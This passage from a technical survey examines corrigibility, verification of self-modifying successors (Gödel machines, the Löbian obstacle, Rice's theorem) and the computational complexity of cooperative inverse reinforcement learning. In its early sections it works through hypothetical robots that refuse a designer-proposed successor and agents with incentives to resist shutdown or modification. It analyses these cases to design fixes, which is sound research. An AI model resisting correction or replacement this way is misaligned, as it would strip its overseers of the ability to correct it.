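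Designers can also include several human models. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that jointly infers an agent's preferences, false beliefs and biases from its movements around a small grid. When the movements fit several explanations, the program keeps them all, and these match the range of explanations that people give. Keeping several explanations protects the robot from becoming certain too early. But if the set of models includes a planner and its exact reverse, only the prior can favour one over the other, so the designers still have to get the prior right.

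If the preserved posterior is wrong, the system's creators will want to replace it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 survey, quotes a definition of corrigibility by Soares and others that covers this case. Under that definition, a corrigible system cooperates with its creators' corrections despite the incentives agents usually have to resist "attempts to shut them down or modify their preferences".

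A robot that guards its posterior has such an incentive. Suppose the designers notice the omission after the 30 mornings and offer the kitchen robot a successor with hot chocolate in its value space. The successor would study the old logs, assign hot chocolate a probability of 72 per cent and serve it. If the right drink is worth 1, the old robot values tea at 0.994 and hot chocolate at 0, so it refuses the successor. It would also refuse a successor that had lost its uncertainty by accident, because it expects either one to serve the person worse. The robot may treat the designers' request as evidence, but that evidence can only move probability between tea and coffee.

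The designers could prepare for this by including a "none of these" hypothesis from the start. Suppose it has a prior of 1 per cent and predicts that the person fills the kettle half the time. After 21 kettle mornings out of 30, its probability is 18 per cent, and after 42 out of 60 it is 65 per cent, because the tea and coffee hypotheses predict her behaviour so badly. If the robot expects the designers' successor to be right whenever "none of these" is true, and wrong otherwise, it accepts the change once that probability passes one half, so the designers would have to wait until some time after the thirtieth morning.

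This also helps with Carey's sign error. His robot assumes that the human recommends a wrong action less than one time in 200, so a single recommendation of the safe action would raise "none of these" from 1 per cent to at least one half. But it wouldn't catch every error. Carey describes a robot that mistakes two different actions for one. It repeatedly sees the human take the better action and predicts her perfectly, but always takes the worse one itself. Because its predictions never fail, the robot gets no sign of its error, so someone outside it has to be able to step in.

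Everitt and colleagues list indifference, ignorance and uncertainty as ways to keep a system open to such interventions. Uncertainty fails when the agent assigns the truth zero probability. In Carey's version of indifference, a slight gain was enough to restore the incentive to resist. An ignorant agent wouldn't resist a new prior, but it might delete a good one by accident.

Gleave sees CIRL and corrigibility as two extremes, one focused on maximising human reward and the other on never doing the wrong thing even when the model is mistaken. He thinks practical systems need some of both, but that nobody has a good theory of how to combine them. A self-modifying robot that combined them would have to protect its posterior from its own changes while letting its designers replace it. Its successors would need to inherit that exception along with the posterior, but a robot that is sure of its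 posterior sees no value in passing the exception on.

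## Checking a successor before switching to it

To pass on its posterior, a robot has to know whether a proposed successor would keep it. Theorem 16 assumes the robot knows this, and Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing the assumption as an important next step. Without that knowledge, even a robot with the right objective can only estimate the risk that the successor would lose the posterior.

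Suppose the office-supply robot could switch to a successor that computes faster, which is worth 1 to the human, but has probability q of reading her demonstration backwards. That fault would lower the average value of the batch by 45, so the robot should switch if q is below 1/45, or about 2.2 per cent. That rule is reasonable for one rewrite, but over 30 rewrites, each with a 2 per cent chance of such a fault, the chance of at least one fault is 45 per cent. A successor with the fault would also have trouble noticing it.

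Testing can lower q, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that even extensive testing is not enough when a mistake could be catastrophic. They cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm that had to make an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want designers to check that a system passes its tests and also to understand why it should work outside them.

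### Proof before rewriting

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives its initial program two parts. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the possible environments, the costs of computing and the machine's utility function. The search generates replacement programs and proofs about them until it proves a "target theorem" of the form

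utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search.

The machine then runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

The right-hand side already includes the value of any better replacement the machine might find later. This leads to Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1, which states that if the axioms are consistent, switching now is better than waiting for the search to produce an alternative. The result is relative to the machine's utility function and axioms, and axioms can be consistent but false. A CIRL robot built in this way would need axioms for its prior and its human model. If the human model were wrong, the robot could validly prove from its axioms that it should make a harmful rewrite. The target theorem also concerns utility rather than the posterior, so the robot would drop its uncertainty if it could prove that doing so gave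 higher expected utility than keeping it.

The proof search can be extremely slow. It tries short programs that might generate a proof, and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks as its length grows. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so the search may take 10²⁰ times as long as running that program directly. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in a limited sense, because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine can replace its search with a faster one if it can prove that doing so is useful.

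A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, since people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. However, some changes that such a machine has trouble proving are obviously safe.

### Trusting a successor that one cannot predict

The proof of Theorem 16 compares what the old and new policies would do after each observation. A robot can't make this comparison for a successor that plans much better than it does, because a robot that could work out all the successor's choices would not need the successor.

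Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one can't predict, especially a system similar to oneself. *Vingean reflection*, a LessWrong page, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would go about it effectively. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents Vingean reflection as part of keeping AI systems aligned with human interests while they improve themselves.

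A robot might argue that its successor will do something unusual only after proving it is a good idea, so whatever the successor does will be good. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) tried to make this argument rigorous in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They admit that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code.

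Their agent has a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. This component suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor with the same design, and both accept only proofs in a formal theory T, which consists of axioms and rules of logic. The argument for trusting the successor then goes as follows:

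1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either use its fallback or take an action for which T contains a proof that it is at least as good.
2. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, the agent needs a guarantee that if T contains a proof of such a statement, the statement is true.
3. The agent accepts only proofs in T, so it has to prove this guarantee in T.

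The last step fails because of Löb's theorem. Write □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". For any theory T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and any statement φ,

if T contains a proof of □φ → φ, then T contains a proof of φ.

The agent can prove the guarantee for a statement only if it can prove the statement itself. Suppose T proved the guarantee for every action open to the kitchen robot's successor, including emptying the kettle onto the floor. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that emptying the kettle onto the floor is at least as good as waiting. It would prove the same of every other action, so no action would be worse than waiting. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the guarantee is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can prove that statement only if T is inconsistent.

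The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if T contains a proof of ψ, then φ". Suppose T contains a proof of ψ. Then T also contains a proof of the equivalent sentence and a proof that ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof of φ, so φ is true by the guarantee. We can carry out this argument inside T, so T contains a proof of "if T contains a proof of ψ, then φ". That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T does contain a proof of ψ, and therefore one of φ.

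Fallenstein and Soares credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with describing this problem, which they call the Löbian obstacle. It applies even to a successor that is an exact copy of the agent. In their model, leaving the code alone counts as choosing a successor, so the agent may be unable to prove that its unchanged program will act well at the next step.

Adding the guarantee to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent could go wrong as a result with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave the job to its successor, which has the same program. It reasons that the successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. The agent concludes that its goal will be met either way, so it waits.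 Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A robot that had to ask a guest about allergies, with no deadline, could put off the question forever by the same reasoning.

If the agent instead uses ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) without the extra guarantee, it can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore has to allow safe rewrites but not endless delay.

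### Partial solutions and their costs

The simplest solution gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and form each later theory by adding a guarantee for the one before it, so that T₇ guarantees the proofs in T₆. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches ZFC and can't justify another. A longer sequence only postpones this. An agent that started with T₁₀₀₀ and justified a new successor every second would reach ZFC in less than 17 minutes.

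Fallenstein and Soares find another approach more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of theories, each guaranteeing the next, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The guarantee covers only statements that a condition holds up to time t, for every t, where a program can check the condition for each t. It can cover "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", for example, but not "Somebody will eventually press the button".

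Claims about discounted reward can also take the required form, because rewards far enough in the future add very little to the total. But this works only if a program can compute the expected utility of every future step. In a CIRL game, that calculation includes the posterior, so the robot must be able to compute the posterior exactly before it can use the proof.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) turned some of this theory into working software by implementing a related principle in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. Their implementation relies on a large-cardinal assumption, which goes beyond the ZFC axioms by asserting that certain very large infinite sets exist.

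*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about an approach by Paul Christiano, explores whether a system that reasons with probabilities, as a CIRL robot does, could avoid the problem by not insisting on proof. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form. Limits on computing power do not automatically solve the problem either. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem that applies to systems with limited memory and speed.

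The LessWrong post *escaping the loebian obstacle* questions whether the obstacle is real. It argues that an agent can believe its reasoning is sound without making that belief part of its logic, and can then trust another agent's proofs for the same reason that it trusts its own. A reply objects that this creates a new system, which justifies trust in the old logic but not in itself. The agent can therefore trust successors that use the old logic, but not successors that also share its belief in that logic. This objection seems right for an agent that needs a proof before it acts. An agent that accepts good but inconclusive evidence can trust more successors, but it takes on the kind of risk that added up to 45 per cent over 30 rewrites.

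Many useful rewrites avoid the obstacle. If a successor looks up likelihoods in a table instead of calculating them, the old robot can compare every entry with its own figures. It needs the guarantee only when it has to trust reasoning it can't reproduce. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, would be willing to assume a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes while the system built on it becomes more powerful. A CIRL robot might keep its rule for updating beliefs unchanged and improve only its planning. It could then verify that each successor had the same rule, but it could never correct a mistake in it.

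### No checker works for every program

No program can examine every proposed successor and always report correctly whether it would preserve the posterior. For any computer program P, we can build a successor that copies the kitchen robot exactly, except that it also runs one step of P each morning. If P ever finishes, the successor permanently stops updating its belief, so it preserves the posterior only if P runs forever. We could therefore use a checker that was right about every successor to determine whether any given program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

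Rice's theorem, which Schmidhuber mentions as a limit on his machine, is more general. It applies to any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written, if some programs have the property and others don't. No procedure can decide correctly for all programs whether they have such a property. One example is "always updates its belief by Bayes' rule".

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses the same construction, with an agent that runs P and misbehaves if P finishes, to prove that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi concludes that practical oversight must restrict the kinds of agent it covers, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on detecting and responding to problems.

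The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular successor. A checker can also answer "don't know", and the robot can refuse any successor the checker hasn't approved. This is safe, but the robot will reject some good successors. Schmidhuber points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine will face only finitely many events in its lifetime.

Checking a successor over even a limited lifetime can be a huge job. If the kitchen robot sees either the kettle or the pan each morning, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible histories of 30 mornings. With ten possible observations each morning, there are 10³⁰. A successor can be designed to need far less checking. For example, if its code uses only the number of kettle mornings, a checker has 31 cases to examine after 30 mornings.

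Nayebi claims that a randomised procedure can efficiently decide whether an agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, while keeping the agent's code and its users' data private. But random tests can miss rare failures. An agent that misbehaves only when 40 random bits match a secret pattern does so about once in a trillion runs. The claim also seems too strong as stated. An agent could choose random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if they made the formula true. A fast test for whether the agent could ever misbehave would also determine whether the formula can be true, and most computer scientists think no fast method can do that for every formula.

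### Restricting what a successor can be

Nayebi's main proposal is to build safety into a small set of objectives that every successor inherits. It starts from five criteria for corrigibility by Soares and others. One of these requires that any agent the system builds also respect shutdown commands. Nayebi argues that an agent maximising a single reward cannot meet all five criteria in every POMDP where it can shut down or can tamper with its reward, and where the reward favours some catastrophic states.

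The proposed agent therefore has separate objectives for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its ordinary task, in that order of priority. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for acting without approval. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the agent's score for waiting from 1 to −1, which reduces its weighted total by 14. The most it could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task together is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so it always waits.

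Theorem 1 establishes this for a one-round off-switch game, even if the human and the agent have private information and the human makes mistakes. It would also hold for Carey's robot with the sign error, as long as the designers kept the faulty task reward within its limits. But the theorem protects the robot's deference, not its posterior, so a successor could lose all its uncertainty about θ and still wait for approval.

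Theorem 3 extends the result to games with several rounds, in which the agent can build other agents. It limits the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible, provided that the learned objectives and the planning are accurate enough. But it assumes that every new agent inherits the five objectives unchanged. This assumption is sensible, but it leaves out the problem of checking whether a successor has those objectives.

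The theorem also applies only to very short-sighted agents. It requires three safety margins to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights and the largest possible contribution from the task. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while M is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9, although Nayebi does not point this out. This means the agent values a reward at the next step less than one-ninth as much as a reward now. Even then, the bound weakens quickly as the game gets longer. When γ is 0.1, the limit on the probability of failure is 11 times as high for two rounds as for one, and 11,111 times as high for five. The one-round theorem is therefore much more useful than the extension to successors.

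A successor that starts out safe must also remain able to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* discusses a 2025 result called the utility–learning tension. It concerns an agent that can edit its set of hypotheses, its rule for updating them and its rule for accepting further edits. An edit that improves the agent's performance now may make later learning unreliable. The capacity of a hypothesis set is, roughly, how many different patterns it can fit. Learning guarantees that hold for any distribution of data survive only if a single limit applies to the capacity of every set the agent's edits could reach.

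A standard result in learning theory shows why capacity matters. A learner with N hypotheses, one of which is correct, needs about 10 × (ln N + 3) examples to be 95 per cent sure of an error rate below 10 per cent. That is 37 examples for two hypotheses and about 168 for a million. If successive rewrites keep multiplying N, no fixed number of human corrections will be enough. Designers could easily check a limit on N, but it would also restrict how far they could widen the value space if they had left something out.

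*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a more restricted design. The agent never changes its base model and can modify only a small adapter and the software around the model. Each change has to pass a statistical check that stays valid no matter when testing stops, and all the changes share a fixed error budget. A budget of 5 per cent might, for example, allow an error probability of 2.5 per cent for the first change and half the previous amount for each later one. To show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the agent would have to pass about 370 tests in a row for the first change and about 990 for the tenth. The budget never runs out, but each change needs more testing than the one before. However, the checks can only select among behaviours that the base model can already produce.

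In practice, AI laboratories train and test each new model rather than proving that it is safe. Nayebi writes that current measures of truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but agents that use tools for hours will need richer data. Even if a successor passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and only in situations like the ones they tested.

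## The computational cost of solving the game

Theorem 16 covers agents that start with an optimal policy, and a Gödel machine has to compare the expected utility of switching with that of waiting. A CIRL robot can't start with an optimal policy or make that comparison without solving its game, or at least calculating how much reward an optimal pair of policies would earn. This takes a few lines of algebra in the office-supply game, but in larger games the work can grow so fast that no computer could finish it.

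### Four classes of problem

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. Work on CIRL refers to four classes:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.
- NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
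- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. NEXP-complete problems have been proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists think the same is true of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

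The usual planning question is whether some policy earns a total reward of at least K in a given number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this question is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state. So planning is tractable for a robot that knows what the person wants, at least if it can list all the states, but may not be if θ is hidden from it.

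### Two players with private information

A CIRL game is a special case of a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several cooperating agents each receive their own partial information. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete even with two agents, as long as the game has fewer steps than states. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs, and any algorithm that does will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

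Counting policies shows where the double exponential comes from. Suppose a player has two actions and privately sees one of two signals after each step. Over five steps, she can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, and a policy picks an action for each, so she has 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. Over ten steps, she has 1,023 situations and more than 10³⁰⁷ policies.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues turns a puzzle about tiles into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a large square grid can be covered using a given list of tile types, when only certain types may sit next to each other. In the game, each player sees one of two randomly chosen squares of the grid and names a tile for it. The players lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling, for example because the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match.

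Neither player knows which square the other has, so each needs a tile ready for every square, and the two can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they share a complete correct tiling. If they could compare squares, they would only have to find two tiles that fit together. The game is short because chance picks the squares one binary digit at a time. Picking both squares on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid takes 40 steps, but a policy for that grid has to cover more than a million squares.

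### What changes when only θ is private

This construction requires both players to have private information. In CIRL only the human has any, and it never changes, so the imaginary coordinator that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to prove their Theorem 1 has much less to track.

Any Dec-POMDP has a coordinator of this kind, but in general its hidden state must include everything each player has privately observed. With two possible signals per step, each player has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. In a CIRL game, the hidden state includes only the world state and θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. A kitchen with 100 states and 10 possible values of θ gives 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts.

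Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the reduced problem may still be very challenging. It is still a POMDP, and its action set is much larger than the robot's. The coordinator chooses one of |Aᴿ| actions for the robot and one of |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules for the human, each of which assigns an action to every θ. If the human has 4 actions, the robot has 5, and there are 10 reward parameters, the coordinator has

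4¹⁰ × 5 = 5,242,880

options at every step. With 20 reward parameters it has about 5.5 trillion.

The rules add mainly to the time needed, not the memory, because a program can try them one after another and reuse the same memory. The usual argument that POMDPs are in PSPACE therefore also works for CIRL games with a polynomial number of steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not give this argument, but it requires only that a single rule can be written down in little space. In this sense CIRL is no harder than an ordinary POMDP, though a program that uses a polynomial amount of memory could still take too long to run in practice.

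### Choosing the human's action separately for each θ

Most of the coordinator's rules are useless. Suppose the office-supply game allows only eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The human can choose any of three batches for each value, so there are 3¹¹ = 177,147 rules. If she never makes fewer paperclips when she likes them more, only 78 remain.

Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the rules by modifying the Bellman update, the basic step of value iteration, an algorithm that plans backwards from the end of the game. A plan for the robot consists of an action to take now and, for each action the human might take, another plan to follow afterwards. The algorithm builds longer plans out of shorter ones and calculates each plan's value in every state and under every θ.

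The robot's plan already contains its response to everything the human could do. If she knows θ, she can therefore work out which of her actions leads to the best result, and the algorithm can do the same calculation for her. Let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action aᴿ and then follows plan v(aᴴ) after seeing the human's action aᴴ. The plan's value is

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ),

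where the maximum is over the human's actions and the sum is over the next states. (The formula writes the reward as depending only on the state and θ.) The coordinator's options shrink to the robot's own actions. In the example above, that means 5 instead of 5,242,880.

Nothing is lost, because the best action under one θ doesn't depend on what the human would have done under another. Once the robot's plan is fixed, filling the kettle gets the same response from the robot whoever does it. If f(θ, a) is the value of human action a under θ, and δ is a rule that assigns an action to every θ, then

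max Σ b(θ) f(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ b(θ) max f(θ, a),

where the maximum on the left is over all rules and the one on the right is over single actions. The algorithm can find the best rule one θ at a time. Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this update still finds an optimal policy for the robot, and that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

In the simplified office-supply game, the robot has three responses to each of three human batches, which makes 27 plans. Checking every pair of a plan and a rule would take 27 × 177,147, or about 4.8 million, checks. With the new update, the algorithm calculates 27 × 11 × 3 = 891 totals. Suppose the robot's plan is to answer staples with staples, a mixture with a mixture, and paperclips with paperclips. If θ is 0.4, the human's three options lead to totals of 55.2, 51 and 36.8, so she makes two staples, and the plan's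 value at that θ is 55.2.

### Humans who make mistakes

The coordinator's rules assume that the human does exactly what her rule says. The new update can drop this assumption by replacing the maximum with an average weighted by the probability that she takes each action. Malik and colleagues require only that these probabilities depend on the values of her actions, including the effect of the robot's later responses. A Boltzmann-rational human meets this condition. With β = 0.5 and θ = 0.4, she would make two staples 89 per cent of the time, one of each 11 per cent, and two paperclips almost never, so the plan would be worth about 54.7 instead of 55.2.

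Their optimality theorem relies on the maximum, so it doesn't cover this case, and one of the usual shortcuts becomes doubtful. Value iteration saves time by discarding any continuation that is never the best one to follow. But with an imperfect human, a bad response to a mistake can be useful because it discourages the mistake. Suppose the robot in the example answered two paperclips with 50 of each item instead of 90 paperclips. The total after that mistake would rise from 36.8 to 50.8, but the plan's value at θ = 0.4 would fall to about 54.4, because the human would now make the mistake 9 per cent of the time. An algorithm that judged each continuation separately might therefore discard part of the best plan.

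### Speed-ups in practice

Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game. Each player can add one unit of any ingredient or do nothing, and both get a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe that the human has in mind. With two ingredients, each player has three actions. The table gives the time that exact value iteration took with each update, along with the number of options the coordinator would have:

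| Possible recipes | Coordinator's options | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard update, which used up all 16 gigabytes of memory on any larger problem.

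Adding ingredients slowed both versions much more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update failed to finish in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modified update removes the exponential growth in |Θ|, but the number of plans still grows quickly because each plan must include a response to every human action. If the human has 4 actions and the robot has 5, there are 5 plans for the last step and 5 × 5⁴ = 3,125 plans for the last two. For the last three, there are 5²¹, or nearly 500 trillion, before the algorithm discards any.

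Larger games therefore need approximate methods, and the update helps with these too. Point-based value iteration, for example, plans only for a sample of the robot's possible beliefs. With five ingredients, the standard version had found nothing of value after an hour. The modified version reached the highest possible value with five, six and seven ingredients. However, the method guarantees only a loose bound on the error. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the error is at most 400 times the largest distance from a reachable belief to the nearest sampled one, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require every reachable belief to be within 0.00025 of a sampled belief.

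Another method, POMCP, estimates the value of each action by simulating many random continuations of the game. After 30,000 simulations of a game with four recipes and four ingredients, a modified version of POMCP averaged a value of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for standard POMCP and 0.51 for a variant designed for teams. The values varied a lot between runs. The largest game in the experiments had about 10 billion states.

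A second test used a Mars rover that a human steers during working hours and that drives itself the rest of the time. Only the human knows which kinds of rock are worth sampling. In the smallest version, she has 4 actions and the rover has 5, as in the example above. Both older methods ran out of memory as soon as the rover could take more than one step per turn. The modified version took no more than two hours to solve a game in which the human and the rover could each take two steps per turn.

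In simulated cooking games with three ingredients, a human and robot playing optimally together always made the right recipe, while a robot that treated the human as an expert working alone failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both robots and knew which one expected to be taught. The robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful across all games, but did significantly better in the hardest ones, which had five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it.

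Computational cost limited each game in this study to two steps. Longer games could be solved only approximately, and the quality of the approximation could have affected the comparison.

### Fixing the human's policy

A designer could try to avoid the two-player problem by assuming that the human follows a fixed policy, as most work on inferring rewards does. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues studied this version in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), where a person has a fixed, hidden goal and an assistant sees everything she does. They proved that choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general, even when the result of every action is certain.

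In the hard cases, the person and the assistant take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. The person sets hers at random and secretly wants one particular clause to be true. Her actions reveal nothing about which clause it is, so the assistant can be sure of satisfying her only if it can make every clause true whatever she does. Deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. A CIRL human would choose her actions to help the assistant, so the result isn't a theorem about CIRL, but it does show that using a fixed human model does not generally remove the computational difficulty of planning.

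Fern and colleagues call these cases "quite pathological", because people's actions usually reveal something about their goals before it is too late to help. So they also studied a more realistic setting, in which the assistant offers help before each of the person's actions and earns a bonus of 1 if it offers the right thing. The person is competent on her own, always accepts useful help and loses nothing from useless offers. In this setting, an assistant that doesn't plan ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. The average number of bonuses it misses is at most the entropy of its prior over goals, which is about 3.3 for ten equally likely goals and about 10 for a thousand.

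### A guaranteed share of the best reward

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked how well an efficient algorithm can do in every game, without assumptions like these. In each of T rounds, the human sees that round's θ and acts, the robot sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They compare the algorithm with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. With 10 values of θ, 4 human actions and 5 robot actions, there are 4¹⁰ × 5⁴, or about 655 million, policy pairs.

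As in the modified Bellman update, the human's policy is easy to find once the robot's is fixed, because she can pick her best action for each θ. The remaining problem is to choose the robot's policy, which we can think of as a menu. Each entry pairs a human action with the robot's response to it. The value of a menu under θ is the reward from its best entry.

One special case of finding the best menu is the maximum coverage problem, in which we must choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Suppose a person might have any of six wishes for breakfast and can press one of two buttons. The robot can prepare tray A, which satisfies wishes 1, 2, 4 and 5, tray B, which satisfies 1, 2 and 3, or tray C, which satisfies 4, 5 and 6. The best menu assigns B to one button and C to the other, satisfying all six wishes. A greedy robot would start with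 A because it satisfies the most wishes, and adding either of the other trays would bring the total to only five.

The greedy method is still guaranteed to cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best k sets cover. Each new set closes at least 1/k of the gap between what the best k sets cover and what the method has covered so far. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains. This fraction is 25 per cent for two buttons and rises towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as the number of buttons grows.

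Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that menus in any game of their kind also have diminishing returns, so adding an entry helps less when the menu is already good. Their algorithm gives fractional weights to pairs of human and robot actions, adjusts the weights as it learns, and rounds them to get a menu, rather than building the menu greedily. It runs in polynomial time and keeps the 63 per cent guarantee, apart from a shortfall due to learning.

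The human and the robot also have to learn the same menu without a central planner. In the proposed solution, the human works out what a planner would have chosen given all the past values of θ, and plays her part of it. The planner rarely changes the menu, so the robot has time to find the right responses by trial and error. The total shortfall then grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two players agree in advance on a code for naming robot policies, the human can announce each change, and the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2), close to the best possible rate. With 4 human actions and 5 robot actions, there are 625 robot policies, so a sequence of five human actions can name any of them.

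After 10,000 rounds, these rates alone would give an average shortfall of 0.1 or 0.01 per round. The full bounds also grow with the number of actions. If we set their unstated constants to 1, the first bound guarantees more than zero reward only after about 500 billion rounds of this small game, and the second only after about 100 million. Such bounds usually overstate the shortfall. These two describe how it grows, but they don't show how soon a real assistant would become useful.

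### Why 63 per cent is the limit

The same link to maximum coverage shows that guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard. For any coverage problem that allows k sets to be chosen, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build a game in which θ is a random element, the human has k actions that serve only as signals, and each robot action corresponds to one of the sets. The reward is 1 if the set the robot picks contains θ and 0 otherwise, so the best possible average reward equals the largest fraction of elements that k sets can cover. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum in maximum coverage is NP-hard, so the same is true of this game.

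Their Theorem 4.3 extends the result to learning over many rounds. Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which k sets cover everything from problems in which no k sets cover much more than 63 per cent. A learner that beat 63 per cent could distinguish them if one ran it on random values of θ and checked whether it ever found a pair of policies that scored too well for the second kind of problem. This test gives no false positives, but it can give false negatives. Problems with a polynomial-time test of this sort make up the class RP, so an efficient learner with a better guarantee would imply that RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

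The hardness result for a single round applies to CIRL. The game built from the coverage problem has one human action followed by one robot action, like the office-supply game, and the robot doesn't need to see its reward. Finding an optimal pair in a CIRL game is therefore NP-hard even if each player acts only once. This is consistent with the modified Bellman update, in which the number of robot plans to consider still grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

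The positive results don't carry over as easily. In the 2026 model, unlike the original game, each round has its own θ and no world state carries over, so the robot has no lasting fact about the person to learn. Because the robot sees the reward, it can keep a separate record for each human action of how well its possible responses have worked. It needs no prior or human model, and it holds no posterior over θ that a successor could preserve. The successor would have to inherit the records and any code the players had agreed on. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest studying long interactions with a fixed preference in future work.

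More computing power would not remove the limit they prove for preferences that can depend on earlier rounds. With three possible wishes and two buttons, the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight satisfies the wish in at least two-thirds of rounds. But the players choose their policies independently, so in every round at least one of the three wishes has no more than a one-half chance of being satisfied. An opponent who sets each θ to that wish keeps the players at least one-sixth of a point per round behind the best fixed pair on average, however long they play.

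### Games that are easier than the worst case

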